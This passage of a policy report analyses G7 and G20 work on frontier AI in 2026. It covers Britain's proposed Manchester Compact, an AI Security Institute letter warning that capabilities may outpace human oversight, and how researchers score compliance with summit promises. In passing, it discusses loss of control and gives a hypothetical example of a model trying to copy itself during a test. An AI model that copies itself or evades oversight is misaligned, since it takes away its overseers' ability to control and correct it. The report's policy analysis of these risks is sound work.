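Alarm about AI grew over the summer, and in September Carney suggested a global body for "technology stability", similar to the Financial Stability Board. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had raised the idea with his G7 counterparts that day and with other G20 countries the Friday before. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that the proposed body would evaluate AI models before their release. Such evaluations would go well beyond anything the G7 had agreed, because the Hiroshima process leaves companies to decide who tests their models.

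The digital ministers met online on 20 October to follow up on Evian. France chaired the meeting, the United States took part and the OECD attended. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for a separate discussion of children's safety online, so the talks on AI security included no government from outside the G7.

France issued a chair's statement afterwards. 春夏冬, working from the Japanese government's provisional translation, explains that the statement divides the risks of frontier models into two kinds. Some come from the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Others come from people who misuse the models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

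The mention of loss of control is the most important advance on the May and June texts. Loss of control is the danger behind most estimates of extinction risk from AI, including Ord's. Once ministers have discussed it by name, officials find it harder to treat frontier AI as only a problem of hackers and bank security.

The ministers then discussed what developers could do to find, assess and reduce risks at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. They were still discussing almost exactly what their leaders had asked companies to do three years earlier, in the first action of the 2023 code. But the chair recorded that approaches in the members' jurisdictions were converging, which would make it easier to agree common rules later.

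The statement is more definite about sharing information. It says the members need a coordinated approach to understanding and sharing information about the risks and incidents connected with frontier models. They would rely on existing work, including the international network of AI testing bodies, the OECD, the main standards organisations and the Hiroshima questionnaire. Companies and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily.

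This choice suits Japan, which can keep promoting the process it started, and it avoids a long argument over who would run a new institution. It also makes Canada's proposed board look unlikely in the near term. The main thing such a board would need is the power to see a model before its release, and none of the existing arrangements on the chair's list gives the G7 that power.

### A high-level group that does not exist yet

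The ministers also considered setting up a dedicated high-level group. Four G7 groups already deal with parts of the subject. One consists of digital officials and another of national cybersecurity agencies. The Cyber Expert Group reports through the finance ministries, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group belongs to the foreign ministries.

Suppose a company discovered that its newest model could break into most banks, and that a foreign government had just stolen it. Financial regulators would want to protect the banks, cybersecurity agencies would need the technical details, and foreign ministries would have to deal with the government responsible. At present, each would hear about it through a different group. The proposed group would connect them, including when a serious problem with a frontier model develops quickly.

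So far, it is only one of several options that the ministers were "able to" consider, in the cautious wording of the chair's statement. They did not decide to create it. If they do, it would coordinate governments and have no authority over a company unless a member used its own laws.

Timing is another difficulty, because France's presidency ends on 31 December and the United States takes over the G7 for 2027. The Americans could let the idea lapse by not scheduling a meeting on it. They could also take it up, and a group they convened would be much more useful than one they only tolerated, because most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

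It is also unclear how firmly the members support the October statement, because it is France's account of a meeting. Every member accepted the exact wording of the ministers' declaration of May and the leaders' paragraph at Evian. The October statement explicitly presents some views as the French presidency's own, such as the view that the risks of frontier AI are inherently global, and reports other points, such as the need to share information about incidents, as outcomes of the members' discussion.

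The chair's statement refers to loss of control and to a high-level group, neither of which appears in the joint texts of May and June. This doesn't prove that anyone objected, since the ministers may simply have had too little time to negotiate a joint text for an online meeting. Some governments pursued the subject separately in the Paris Call on AI safety, announced on 9 November in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

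### Voluntary for companies, easy for governments

The G7's own members have made very few commitments on AI that they could fail to meet. Officials can keep a promise to "further discuss" AI by holding a single meeting. Promises to share information "as appropriate" are nearly as easy to keep, because each government decides what is appropriate. A researcher who assessed these commitments in a year would probably have to score them all as fully met.

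The code works best for companies that are already careful, which need it least. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities can describe those tests in a report with little extra work. One that cuts corners to keep up with its competitors can stay out, or take part and write very little. The code may still help companies' safety staff, who can cite it when they argue for more time or money, but their case would be much stronger if the law required the tests.

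National and European law does bind companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties. The American order to Anthropic was more direct. It took effect within days and cut off customers around the world. The other six members complained about it over lunch but could do nothing more.

The G7 has combined informal agreement with national law before. Its missile export rules are voluntary, but a company that ignores them can face prosecution under its own country's export laws. The members could do something similar with the Hiroshima code without signing a treaty. Each could require its own developers to test for weapons risks and loss of control before release, and to answer the OECD's questionnaire truthfully.

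That would take a decision from the United States above all. The other members can set conditions for models sold in their markets, as the EU does, but a company may finish a dangerous model and use it internally long before offering it abroad. Only the government of the country where the company works can easily send someone to inspect the model.

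## What has the G20 agreed on advanced AI, and what does Britain want from it in 2027?

The G20 has had principles on AI since 2019, but they are non-binding and place very few demands on the companies that build the most capable models. The G20's latest text, which innovation ministers adopted at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026, is mainly about putting AI to use faster, and it leaves each country to make its own rules. Britain holds the presidency in 2027 and wants the G20 to do more. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep people in control of AI, though the government has not said whether the agreement would be binding.

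### The principles of 2019

G20 ministers adopted the group's AI principles in June 2019, under Japan's presidency, and leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit later that month. The ministers took the wording from a recommendation the OECD had issued in May. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, and be robust, secure and safe. People should be able to understand and challenge its results, and those who build or run it should be accountable for how it works.

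Two passages could apply to loss of control. In one, the ministers asked for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", and in the other they asked developers to manage risks at every stage of a system's life. They did not define how much human control is enough, or give anyone the job of checking. In 2024 the OECD added to its own version that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks undue harm, but this did not change the G20's text.

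A government that wants a sentence on human control can start from the wording of the old principles, which the United States and China have already accepted. Trump and Xi both attended the Osaka summit, and ministers acknowledged the principles again at Chapel Hill.

Later summits dealt mostly with how AI could be used. In New Delhi in 2023, leaders favoured rules that encourage innovation while taking account of the risks, and in Rio de Janeiro in 2024 they recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation. The Johannesburg declaration of 2025 linked AI to development goals and digital equity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The declaration could hardly make frontier models safer, because the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, boycotted the summit.

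*The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov 2025) takes a more favourable view of this record. Turobov reviews nine years of documents and finds that the G20's approach stayed cooperative through changes of presidency and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. That is a fair reading, but cooperation was easy while no text required a member to restrain its own companies. Turobov also describes the G20's framework as sector-specific, so the American proposal in 2026 to handle AI sector by sector was a smaller break with the past than it seemed.

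### The American and Canadian arguments

The US has made new technology one of the core themes of its 2026 G20 presidency, and has treated AI chiefly as a source of growth. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios hosted the innovation ministers at Chapel Hill on 1 and 2 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were due to attend in person, and Elon Musk spoke by video.

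As the meeting opened, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in which a White House official said that the United States, as host, would press the other members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Vice President JD Vance had made a related argument at an earlier AI summit in Paris, where he warned against paralysing the technology with regulation and the United States refused to sign the joint statement.

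The American argument is persuasive for everyday uses of AI. A medicines regulator already knows how to judge whether a diagnostic tool is safe, and a bank supervisor knows what happens when a lending model goes wrong. A new AI agency would have to learn both jobs and might duplicate rules that already work.

It is much weaker for dangers that could kill people on a global scale. A model that can help design a virus, or that its developer can no longer switch off, does not fall within any one sector. It may also become dangerous inside the company that built it, before a hospital or bank has used it and before any existing regulator has a reason to examine it.

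Canada signalled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Trust also has economic value, because people and firms are slow to adopt technology they think is unsafe. Three weeks later Canada was promoting its "technology stability" board to G7 and G20 governments, although the United States had asked them not to create bodies of that kind.

Stan reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that week that cyber risk driven by AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The warning gave both Canada and the United States evidence for their positions. An international body had noticed a danger that crosses borders, as Canada would hope, but it was an existing body with expertise in one sector, which is what the Americans prefer.

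The American position may also be less settled than it looked. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that officials came to Chapel Hill to show unity, while the Commerce Department and the White House technology office disagreed in private.

### What ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

The ministers adopted a statement with six parts and a longer set of policy principles. The British government published the G20 (2026) statement two days later. Its parts cover policies that favour innovation, AI in public services, training for workers, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains.

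The most important sentence for any future agreement appears in both documents. In it, the G20 ministers asked each government to make its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" when it regulates new technologies. They added that countries could still take part in international discussions.

The sentence does not forbid an international agreement. States use their sovereignty when they sign a treaty, and a government could develop its own policy by deciding to adopt a common standard. Britain can therefore accept the sentence and still propose a Compact. But any government that dislikes the proposal can quote the sentence and argue for a strict reading, which would make the G20 a place to talk about AI while each government decides alone.

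In G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers set out how governments should treat a new technology from the laboratory to the market. They aim to:

- apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate;
- confine new regulation to "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address";
- let companies try out products under supervision, with exemptions from some rules;
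- favour standards that specify a result and leave companies to choose how to achieve it;
- count the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they consider regulation.

Neither document calls on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Several news reports went further than the documents, including The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), which described the principles as such a call. The White House official's request may have shaped the meeting, but it was not included in the agreed G20 text, so a member can create an AI regulator, or propose an international one, without breaking any promise made at Chapel Hill.

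The ministers did not mention frontier models, loss of control, biological weapons or the reporting of AI incidents. They wanted AI to be "secure and trustworthy", a phrase they repeated without defining. In the part on standards, they affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumer choice works for picking a writing assistant, but it does not help with a model that endangers people who never bought it.

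"We had all 20 countries agree," Lutnick said, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). South Africa was absent, and the ministers described themselves as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", which avoids speaking for South Africa. China accepted the text a day after blocking paragraphs at the finance ministers' meeting. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) also contrasts the two meetings.

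TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* called the accord a fragile détente and reported that European delegates remained apprehensive. It suggested that Washington and Beijing both want outside rules to be weak in order to protect their companies, which is plausible but speculative. A simpler explanation for the consensus is that the text let every member keep its existing policies, including the European Union's AI Act.

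### Burnham's path to the Compact

In September, two months after becoming prime minister, Burnham travelled to the UN General Assembly and told reporters that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a worldwide agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He thought Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

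Burnham was due to address the Assembly on the evening of 22 September and ask countries to work together on AI for good. The next morning, Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham thought governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI. Burnham also said he did not want to be a "doom-monger". He was about to have his first meeting as prime minister with Trump, who has acknowledged some of the risks of AI but called warnings that it threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX".

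Three weeks earlier, Burnham's government had accepted the Chapel Hill text. Britain will have to explain why it now wants more than it settled for in September, although the two positions don't directly contradict each other, since the ministers allowed for international discussions.

A warning from its own specialists changed the government's tone. On 29 November AISI's two directors sent Burnham a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day he read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. One of those MPs published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

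The directors wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. It might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They were "highly uncertain", but believed that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors' letter also said there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always behaves as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will work on more capable systems. The directors also cited OpenAI's estimate that the work its research agents did in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares. That figure measures how heavily OpenAI used the agents,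 so it is weaker evidence of how much they sped up the research.

The letter is a judgement by officials, not a measurement, but AISI's judgement deserves more weight than most because the institute tests models from several companies and sells none of them. Government advisers also rarely say so plainly that nobody knows how to guarantee the behaviour of a product already in wide use.

Burnham also had a more immediate worry, AI-assisted cyberattacks. He told the committee that organisations had reported more of them in November than in the previous six months combined. One recent attack hit the government department that pays pensions and benefits, and he said its speed suggested the attackers had used AI.

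### The four guardrails

Burnham told the committee that he wanted to start a conversation about "global guardrails", a word he credited to Trump. His office announced the plan the same day, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the aim as agreeing a Manchester Compact during Britain's G20 year. The core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Under it come four guardrails:

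1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham told MPs that there must be control "at every level".
2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent checks.** Outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the companies, an idea missing from his office's announcement.
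4. **AI for good.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

The first three bear directly on loss of control, and they depend on one another. A developer can step in only if it notices a problem. Other companies and governments learn about the problem only if the developer reports it, and they can trust the report only if someone independent has checked. The G7's voluntary code includes similar measures, but the main addition here is that outsiders would check on developers instead of relying on the developers' own accounts.

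Britain has offered practical help through AISI, which will evaluate companies' models and share its expertise with other countries. Before the Miami summit, it is due to publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss. The latest budget put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services, though the government has not said how much is for testing.

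None of this requires a new international body. Britain may have avoided proposing one because of the American objection, or because it already has AISI. Either way, the Compact has a better chance of American support than Canada's board. But AISI belongs to one government, and China or India might not accept a British agency as the judge of their companies.

### What Britain has not defined

The government has not said what legal form the Compact would take. "Compact" can mean a binding treaty or a political declaration, and the announcement refers only to "international agreement". It does not mention ratification, a court, penalties or a deadline for compliance. Since G20 texts are normally political promises, the Compact would probably be one too unless its members separately negotiated a treaty.

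It is also unclear who would make the promises. The announcement is addressed to nations, but three of the four guardrails describe what developers should do. Governments could promise to pass laws requiring developers to do these things, companies could sign up directly, or both could happen. Getting companies to sign is quicker, but a company can withdraw when a competitor pulls ahead.

If AISI is right that nobody can make sure a model always acts as intended, no developer can today fully satisfy the first guardrail, on control. Applying it strictly would mean stopping work on the most capable models until somebody finds a way to guarantee control, whereas a loose reading would only require developers to do their best, which the careful ones already say they do. Burnham has not called for a halt, so negotiators will have to find something in between, such as a list of abilities that a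 model must not have unless its developer can show that people can reliably shut it down.

Incident reporting raises easier questions, but the Compact doesn't answer them. It sets no deadline, doesn't define an incident and names no office to receive reports. Without a definition, a company could decide that a model trying to copy itself during a test doesn't count, though that might be the most important incident of the year. Britain's own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill shows the detail needed. It would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that don't comply.

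Someone would need to choose the independent experts and guarantee their access, and the experts would need to be free to publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies have legitimate reasons to hide some details, including security. But if a company alone decides what to remove, readers cannot tell whether it removed a trade secret or something embarrassing.

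Finally, the government has not said what would happen if the experts found a dangerous model. They might advise the company, warn governments or stop the release. The difference is large because a check that cannot delay a release gives the public information but little protection.

Britain could settle some of these questions on its own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could require it to admit inspectors and report incidents. Instead, Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage and lets Britain copy whatever the G20 agrees.

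Even so, it is probably a mistake for Britain to wait for the negotiations to settle everything. A working British inspection scheme would show other governments what the third guardrail means in practice and what it costs, and it would remain in place if the negotiations failed. The government has not ruled out such a scheme. In September its AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Byrne's committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

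### Comparing the Compact with Chapel Hill

The two texts have different purposes. At Chapel Hill, ministers asked how to get useful technology into more hands, and the Compact is about keeping the most powerful models under control. They overlap enough to allow a comparison:

| Subject | Manchester Compact | Chapel Hill texts | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can spot a failure and step in | AI should be "secure and trustworthy" | Compatible, but only the Compact mentions control |
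| Transparency | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Countries share good practice voluntarily | Compatible if reporting is voluntary |
| Independent checks | Outside experts examine how developers manage risks | Real-world testing and better measurement of AI | Conflict likely if access is compulsory |
| Benefits and access | Use AI for good and keep it from bad actors | Adopt AI widely and promote access to trustworthy models | Same hopes, some conflict over access |
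| Rule-making | Urgent international agreement | Each member develops its own policies | Depends on the Compact's legal form |

Britain's best argument is that the Compact carries out what ministers agreed at Chapel Hill. They accepted new rules for novel problems that existing law cannot handle. AI that improves itself without human direction is clearly a novel problem, and no bank supervisor or medicines agency is responsible for it. The ministers also supported international standards that specify results, and the standards AISI is about to publish could fit that description.

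The Carolina Principles and Britain's approach differ somewhat on who should write those standards. The Principles refer to standards that are "voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led", at least for the early development of a technology. AISI is a government institute, and Burnham wants governments to take the biggest decisions. As a practical compromise, AISI and its counterparts abroad could specify what a test must show, while companies and standards bodies work out the methods.

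The sharper conflict is over delay. Under the Carolina Principles, governments should count what people lose when a useful product arrives late. Independent checks take time, and they would be pointless if a bad result could never hold up a release. But the ministers listed this loss "among other factors", so a government may decide that checking a handful of frontier models is worth a few weeks' wait.

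The two texts differ on access to AI models, which is easy to miss because both emphasise AI's benefits. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate powerful models "in the hands of good actors". The Chapel Hill ministers wanted members to promote access to secure and trustworthy models. Companies in both America and China publish model weights for anyone to download, and they cannot then choose who uses the models. If the fourth guardrail covers such models, firms and countries that depend on them will resist it. Exempting them would leave criminals an easy alternative to the restricted models.

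Ministers at Chapel Hill also adopted *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which concerns workers and industry. It has nothing to do with Britain's proposal, despite the similar name.

### What a consensus version might lose

If every G20 member had to accept the Compact under the usual rules, the text could still mention each guardrail without requiring any company or government to change anything. In an imaginary but realistic version, leaders might "recognise the importance of appropriate human oversight", "encourage developers to share information about risks on a voluntary basis" and "welcome independent evaluation where national law allows".

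The duty to report incidents would probably weaken first, because companies fear lawsuits and governments fear revealing what their own agencies know. Independent access would be even harder to keep. The United States and China both treat their leading AI companies as strategic assets, and neither will readily admit foreign experts who might learn how the models work. They may accept national inspectors more easily, which would be a reasonable concession if inspectors in different countries used the same tests and shared the results.

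The promise to use AI for good would remain almost unchanged, since it closely resembles what leaders said in New Delhi and ministers said at Chapel Hill. But of the four guardrails, it does least to reduce the risk of extinction. A Compact that kept this promise but weakened the other three guardrails could look like a success without reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

A diluted text would still have some value if it had the whole G20 naming loss of control as a danger, because officials could cite it later. But Britain would do better to protect one specific promise than four general ones. For example, members could agree that any company training a model above a stated level of capability must report certain incidents to its own government within a fixed number of days, and that governments will pass the warnings on. Such an agreement would respect national sovereignty, require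 no new body, and be easy to check afterwards.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) likewise says Britain has a chance to lead on preventing loss of control, but concludes that Britain needs American and Chinese support. Burnham has some reason to be optimistic about the companies, at least. He told MPs that people in leading AI labs had themselves said intervention was needed, because development was accelerating without guardrails. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

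### The Miami summit

G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Burnham expects the handover to Britain to happen there. He announced the guardrails two weeks before the summit and ten days before the sherpas' last meeting. That is too late to negotiate anything detailed, and he has presented the guardrails as the start of a conversation that Britain will continue in 2027.

The more urgent matter for Britain is what the leaders say about the Carolina Principles. If the leaders endorse the principles unchanged, Britain will inherit the sovereignty sentence with their authority behind it, but also the allowance for new rules on novel problems. A sentence discouraging new oversight bodies, as the White House wanted in September, would be much more awkward for Britain, though Britain could block it.

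It could also ask for a modest addition, such as a line recognising that frontier AI raises questions of human control and welcoming further discussion under the next presidency. That would commit nobody to the Compact, but it would give British officials an agreed reason to put loss of control on the agenda of their first meetings, so they would not have to argue in January about whether the G20 should discuss it.

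## Do members keep the promises they make at summits?

G7 members scored 80% for keeping the promises they made at their 2025 summit, and G20 members scored 70% for those from 2024. Research groups at the University of Toronto produce both scores, and have rated the G7's promises since 1996 and the G20's since its leaders first met in 2008. The scores are fairly good evidence of which governments acted on a promise, but much weaker evidence that the summit caused the action or that the action made anyone safer. Few of the recent scores concern dangers that could kill a large part of humanity.

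### How the researchers score a promise

Both groups follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). The manual counts a statement in a communiqué as a promise if the leaders publicly and jointly commit themselves to a future action, in terms precise enough for an outsider to check. The verbs "pledge" and "will" indicate a promise, "welcome" and "note" do not, and "support" and "encourage" may, depending on the context. Researchers usually count a sentence with two separate goals as two promises, so a single summit can produce well over 100.

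The raters cannot assess every promise, so they choose a sample, whose size depends partly on how many volunteers they have. They look for important promises that together represent the summit's themes and the forum's traditional subjects, which include arms control. They also prefer promises that a government can at least partly carry out within a year and that leave public evidence of whether it did so.

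Analysts then search official documents and news reports for what each member did between the end of one summit and shortly before the next. They give each member one of three ratings:

- **+1** if it carried out the promise fully or nearly so;
- **0** if it carried out part of the promise or has work in progress;
- **−1** if it failed, acted against the promise, or left no evidence of having done anything.

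Finally, they average the members' ratings and convert the result to a percentage:

percentage = (mean score + 1) / 2 × 100

If five of eight members earn +1, two earn 0 and one earns −1, the ratings add up to 4. The mean is then 0.5 and the percentage is 75%.

Only five of the eight members kept the promise, so that figure is not the share of members that complied. Nor is it the share of the promised work that was done. A score of 50% is even less clear, because it could mean that all eight members made a start, or that four kept the promise and four broke it.

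### The latest scores

*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) rated how well members kept 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made at Kananaskis. The average score was 80%, down from 92% for the 2024 summit and 96% for 2023. The European Union came first with 95%, followed by Canada with 93%. France and the United States each scored 73%, and Japan came last with 65%. Every member fully kept four of these promises, on quantum technology, biodiversity, border management and infrastructure. The promise with the lowest score, 31%, was a plan to set minimum standards for trade in critical minerals.

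The most recent full-year scores for the G20 cover the Rio de Janeiro summit of November 2024. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, rated 13 of the summit's 174 promises. None of the 13 was kept in full by every member. Members' scores varied much more than in the G7. Brazil and the European Union scored 92%, Russia and Argentina 42%, and the United States 27%.

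A change of president explains the American score. Joe Biden agreed to the Rio promises two months before Trump took office, and the United States then failed on eight of them, including those on health and disaster risk. It did far better on the Kananaskis promises, which Trump himself had accepted. The comparison is rough because the two sets of promises cover different subjects, but it suggests that governments may not keep summit promises made by their predecessors.

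Scores by subject are available for the G7 over several decades. Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counted a record 70 promises on these subjects and quantum technology in 2025. The same volume, prepared for the Evian summit, includes *G7 performance on health* and *G7 performance on climate change*. The table sets their averages beside the latest ratings:

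| Subject | G7 average over the years | Recent G7 rating | Latest G20 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and other digital technology | 74% on 22 promises | 88% for each of two AI promises (2025) | No AI promise rated |
| Health | 76% on 106 promises | 69% on wildfires and health (2025) | 83% on health systems |
| Climate | 74% on 103 promises | 69% on reducing wildfire risk (2025) | 67% on emissions |
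| Weapons | – | 94% on export controls (2024) | No weapons promise rated |

Both AI promises from Kananaskis, on small firms and energy systems, were about using AI more, not controlling it. The G20 has given researchers little to rate on AI. Its leaders made 195 promises at Johannesburg in 2025, but the G7 Research Group counted only five on AI, most of them unambitious.

Members have kept their health promises best in an emergency. Compliance averaged 90% for promises on Covid-19, compared with 79% for older infectious diseases such as tuberculosis and malaria, according to *G7 France: The Évian Summit*. This fits the G20 members' view that their forum works best in a crisis.

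The weapons score comes from the G7 Research Group's *Non-Proliferation*, an assessment of a 2024 promise to strengthen controls on exports with military uses. Seven members complied fully and Britain partly. The group reported the result as 84%, but its own formula gives 94%. The samples from Kananaskis and Rio included no promise on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### What goes with a higher score

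The researchers have long looked for features of a promise, or of the year in which leaders made it, that go with better compliance. Most of their tests compare the average score of promises that have the feature with the average of those that lack it, or with the average for the whole subject. Some of the main results for the G7 are:

| Feature | Promises studied | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Environment ministers met that year | 103 on climate | 10% higher |
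| The promise names the UN climate convention | 103 on climate | 79%, against 74% overall |
| The promise has a deadline | 103 on climate | 76%, against 74% overall |
| Ambitious wording | 21 from the 1996 summit | 78%, against 60% for the rest |
| Ambitious wording | Economic policy, 17 of them ambitious | 88%, against 81% for the rest |
| Foreign ministers met or issued statements about 14 times a year, not twice | Ukraine, 2014–2024 | 88%, against 79% |

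None of these comparisons is an experiment. Environment ministers are more likely to meet in years when governments already care about the climate, and that could explain both the meetings and the higher scores. Yudina, who compiled the Ukraine figures, recommends that foreign ministers keep meeting often, but Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 is an even more obvious explanation for those figures, because it gave G7 governments a powerful reason both to meet and to keep their promises.

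Deadlines seem to make almost no difference to compliance with climate promises. Kokotsis found a similarly small difference for energy, where promises with deadlines scored 88% against an average of 85%. The length of a deadline may matter more than whether there is one. Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021) found that G20 members complied better with climate promises that had deadlines of six months or less.

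The evidence is mixed on whether members comply better with strongly worded promises. Kirton and colleagues found that G20 members complied better with climate promises that used weaker language. An earlier paper by Rapson and Kirton, *Raising Compliance with G20 Commitments*, suggested that for G20 promises in general, members complied better when the language was stronger. It also suggested that a ministers' meeting on the same subject may help.

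Small samples make such results fragile. In the 1996 comparison, from Kirton's *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (2026), only nine promises had weak wording. Two of those scored 25%. One was about enforcing UN resolutions on Iraq and Libya, and the other about supporting an organisation that was to supply North Korea with energy in return for a freeze on its nuclear programme. Both were unusually hard cases. Without them, the weak promises average 70%, which cuts the gap by more than half.

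Rapson and Kirton (2024) later concluded that compliance depends largely on outside circumstances. They therefore turned to predicting which promises members are likely to break, and built free online simulators so that leaders could give those promises more attention. This seems a sensible use of the data, because a prediction can be useful even when nobody knows exactly why a promise is at risk.

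A follow-up meeting of ministers is still worth holding for a presidency that wants action on AI or pandemics, because it takes little effort and requires somebody to report on what has happened since the summit. But the evidence gives no reason to expect that a meeting or a better verb in the commitment will improve compliance much when a government does not want to act.

### Easy promises and early starts

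A vague promise is easier to keep than an exact one. In 2024 G7 leaders reaffirmed their "commitment to accelerating progress" towards the UN's goal of good health for everyone. Nearly any health programme would count, and members scored 94% for compliance, according to the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025). In 2019 they had promised to strengthen primary health care in the Sahel region of Africa, with a particular focus on women. Members scored 13% in the group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2020). They still had several months left to act, but the analysts had found no action by six of the eight members.

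Kirton has proposed a correction that halves the score of any promise with weak wording. This lowers the interim score for the Kananaskis promises from 75% to 61%. Kirton also writes that members' compliance with the weaker promises was "only 35%", which is misleading because that score has already been halved. Before the correction, the weaker promises scored about 70%, not far below the 78% for the ambitious ones.

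The correction also measures the strength of a verb rather than the difficulty of the task. In 1975 leaders said they were "determined to overcome" high unemployment, and Kirton counts this as ambitious although it committed them to no particular policy. "Develop a roadmap" counts as weak, and so does the promise of a plan for critical minerals, even though it called for a specific document with specific contents. The minerals promise had the lowest score of all 20, and without it the gap between weak and ambitious promises at Kananaskis almost disappears.

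A better test of a promise would be what the government has to change to keep it. *G7 France: The Évian Summit* notes that high scores on development consistently came from cheap actions within leaders' direct control. *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton and Cormier, 2015) reports a similar pattern in older ratings, with 87% for trade promises but only about 61% for promises on interest rates and inflation, which governments influence but don't fully control.

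Members also get credit for things they would have done anyway. Under the Global Governance Program's rules, a government can earn +1 for fulfilling a promise by chance, or for completing it before the summit, for example by ratifying a treaty, as long as it does not reverse course. The researchers reason that a government that could have backed out and chose not to has also kept its promise. That is fair for judging which governments are reliable, but it means the score does not measure what the summit added.

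Measuring compliance from one summit to the next is also difficult because some promises take longer than a year and others have no clear end date. For example, the researchers had to interpret "medium term" in the 2009 promise on fossil fuel subsidies as five or six years. For long-term promises, they work out how much a member should have done so far. This method works better for a pledge of money than for research that may produce nothing for nine years and then a vaccine in the tenth.

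### The promises nobody rates

The researchers rated 14% of the Kananaskis promises and 7% of those from Rio. They say their selection method, which is not random, should produce a representative set, but they concede that a chosen promise is not always the most important one on its subject.

That concession matters for existential risk because researchers rated 21 promises from the G7's 1996 summit but not its promise to complete a nuclear test ban, which was one of the G7's clearest successes on nuclear weapons. Preferring promises that members can carry out within a year could also leave out slow preventive work, although analysts using the manual are supposed to include some promises on prevention and long-term change.

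Summits can matter in other ways too. The Global Governance Program points out that leaders may establish a principle, put a new subject on the agenda or reach an understanding in private. The discussion of "trusted partners" for AI over lunch at Evian is a good example, since analysts can't score an agreement that leaders never wrote down.

Relying on public evidence biases the scores. If analysts find nothing, they assume the member did nothing, which disadvantages governments that publish little. They may also stop looking once they have about eight actions that together justify full marks, and a large government that announces a lot can reach that number fairly easily. The researchers acknowledge that missing information probably lowers some scores, and they invite corrections. The Rio report presents their evidence over 1,554 pages, so a government that thinks its rating is unfair can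 see exactly what the analysts counted.

### Compliance and effect

Even when members keep their promises, the problem may not shrink. In 1996 the G7 said it would keep working hard on the Biological Weapons Convention, "including the establishment of an effective verification mechanism". Members scored 67% for compliance, but the convention still has no inspectors.

The Rio promise on climate raises a similar doubt. Leaders recognised the need for "deep, rapid and sustained reductions" in greenhouse gases, and members scored 67% for compliance over the following year. Many governments were preparing new national climate pledges that year. According to the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, these pledges require no faster annual cuts than the previous ones did. The United States began to leave the Paris climate agreement in January 2025, but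 Wu and Kaur still rated it partly compliant.

The G20's overall score also does not reflect the decline in effectiveness that most of its members perceive. The score for Rio was 70%, close to the G20 Research Group's all-time average of 71%. The members may be mistaken, but more likely they mean something else by effectiveness, such as reaching agreements worth keeping.

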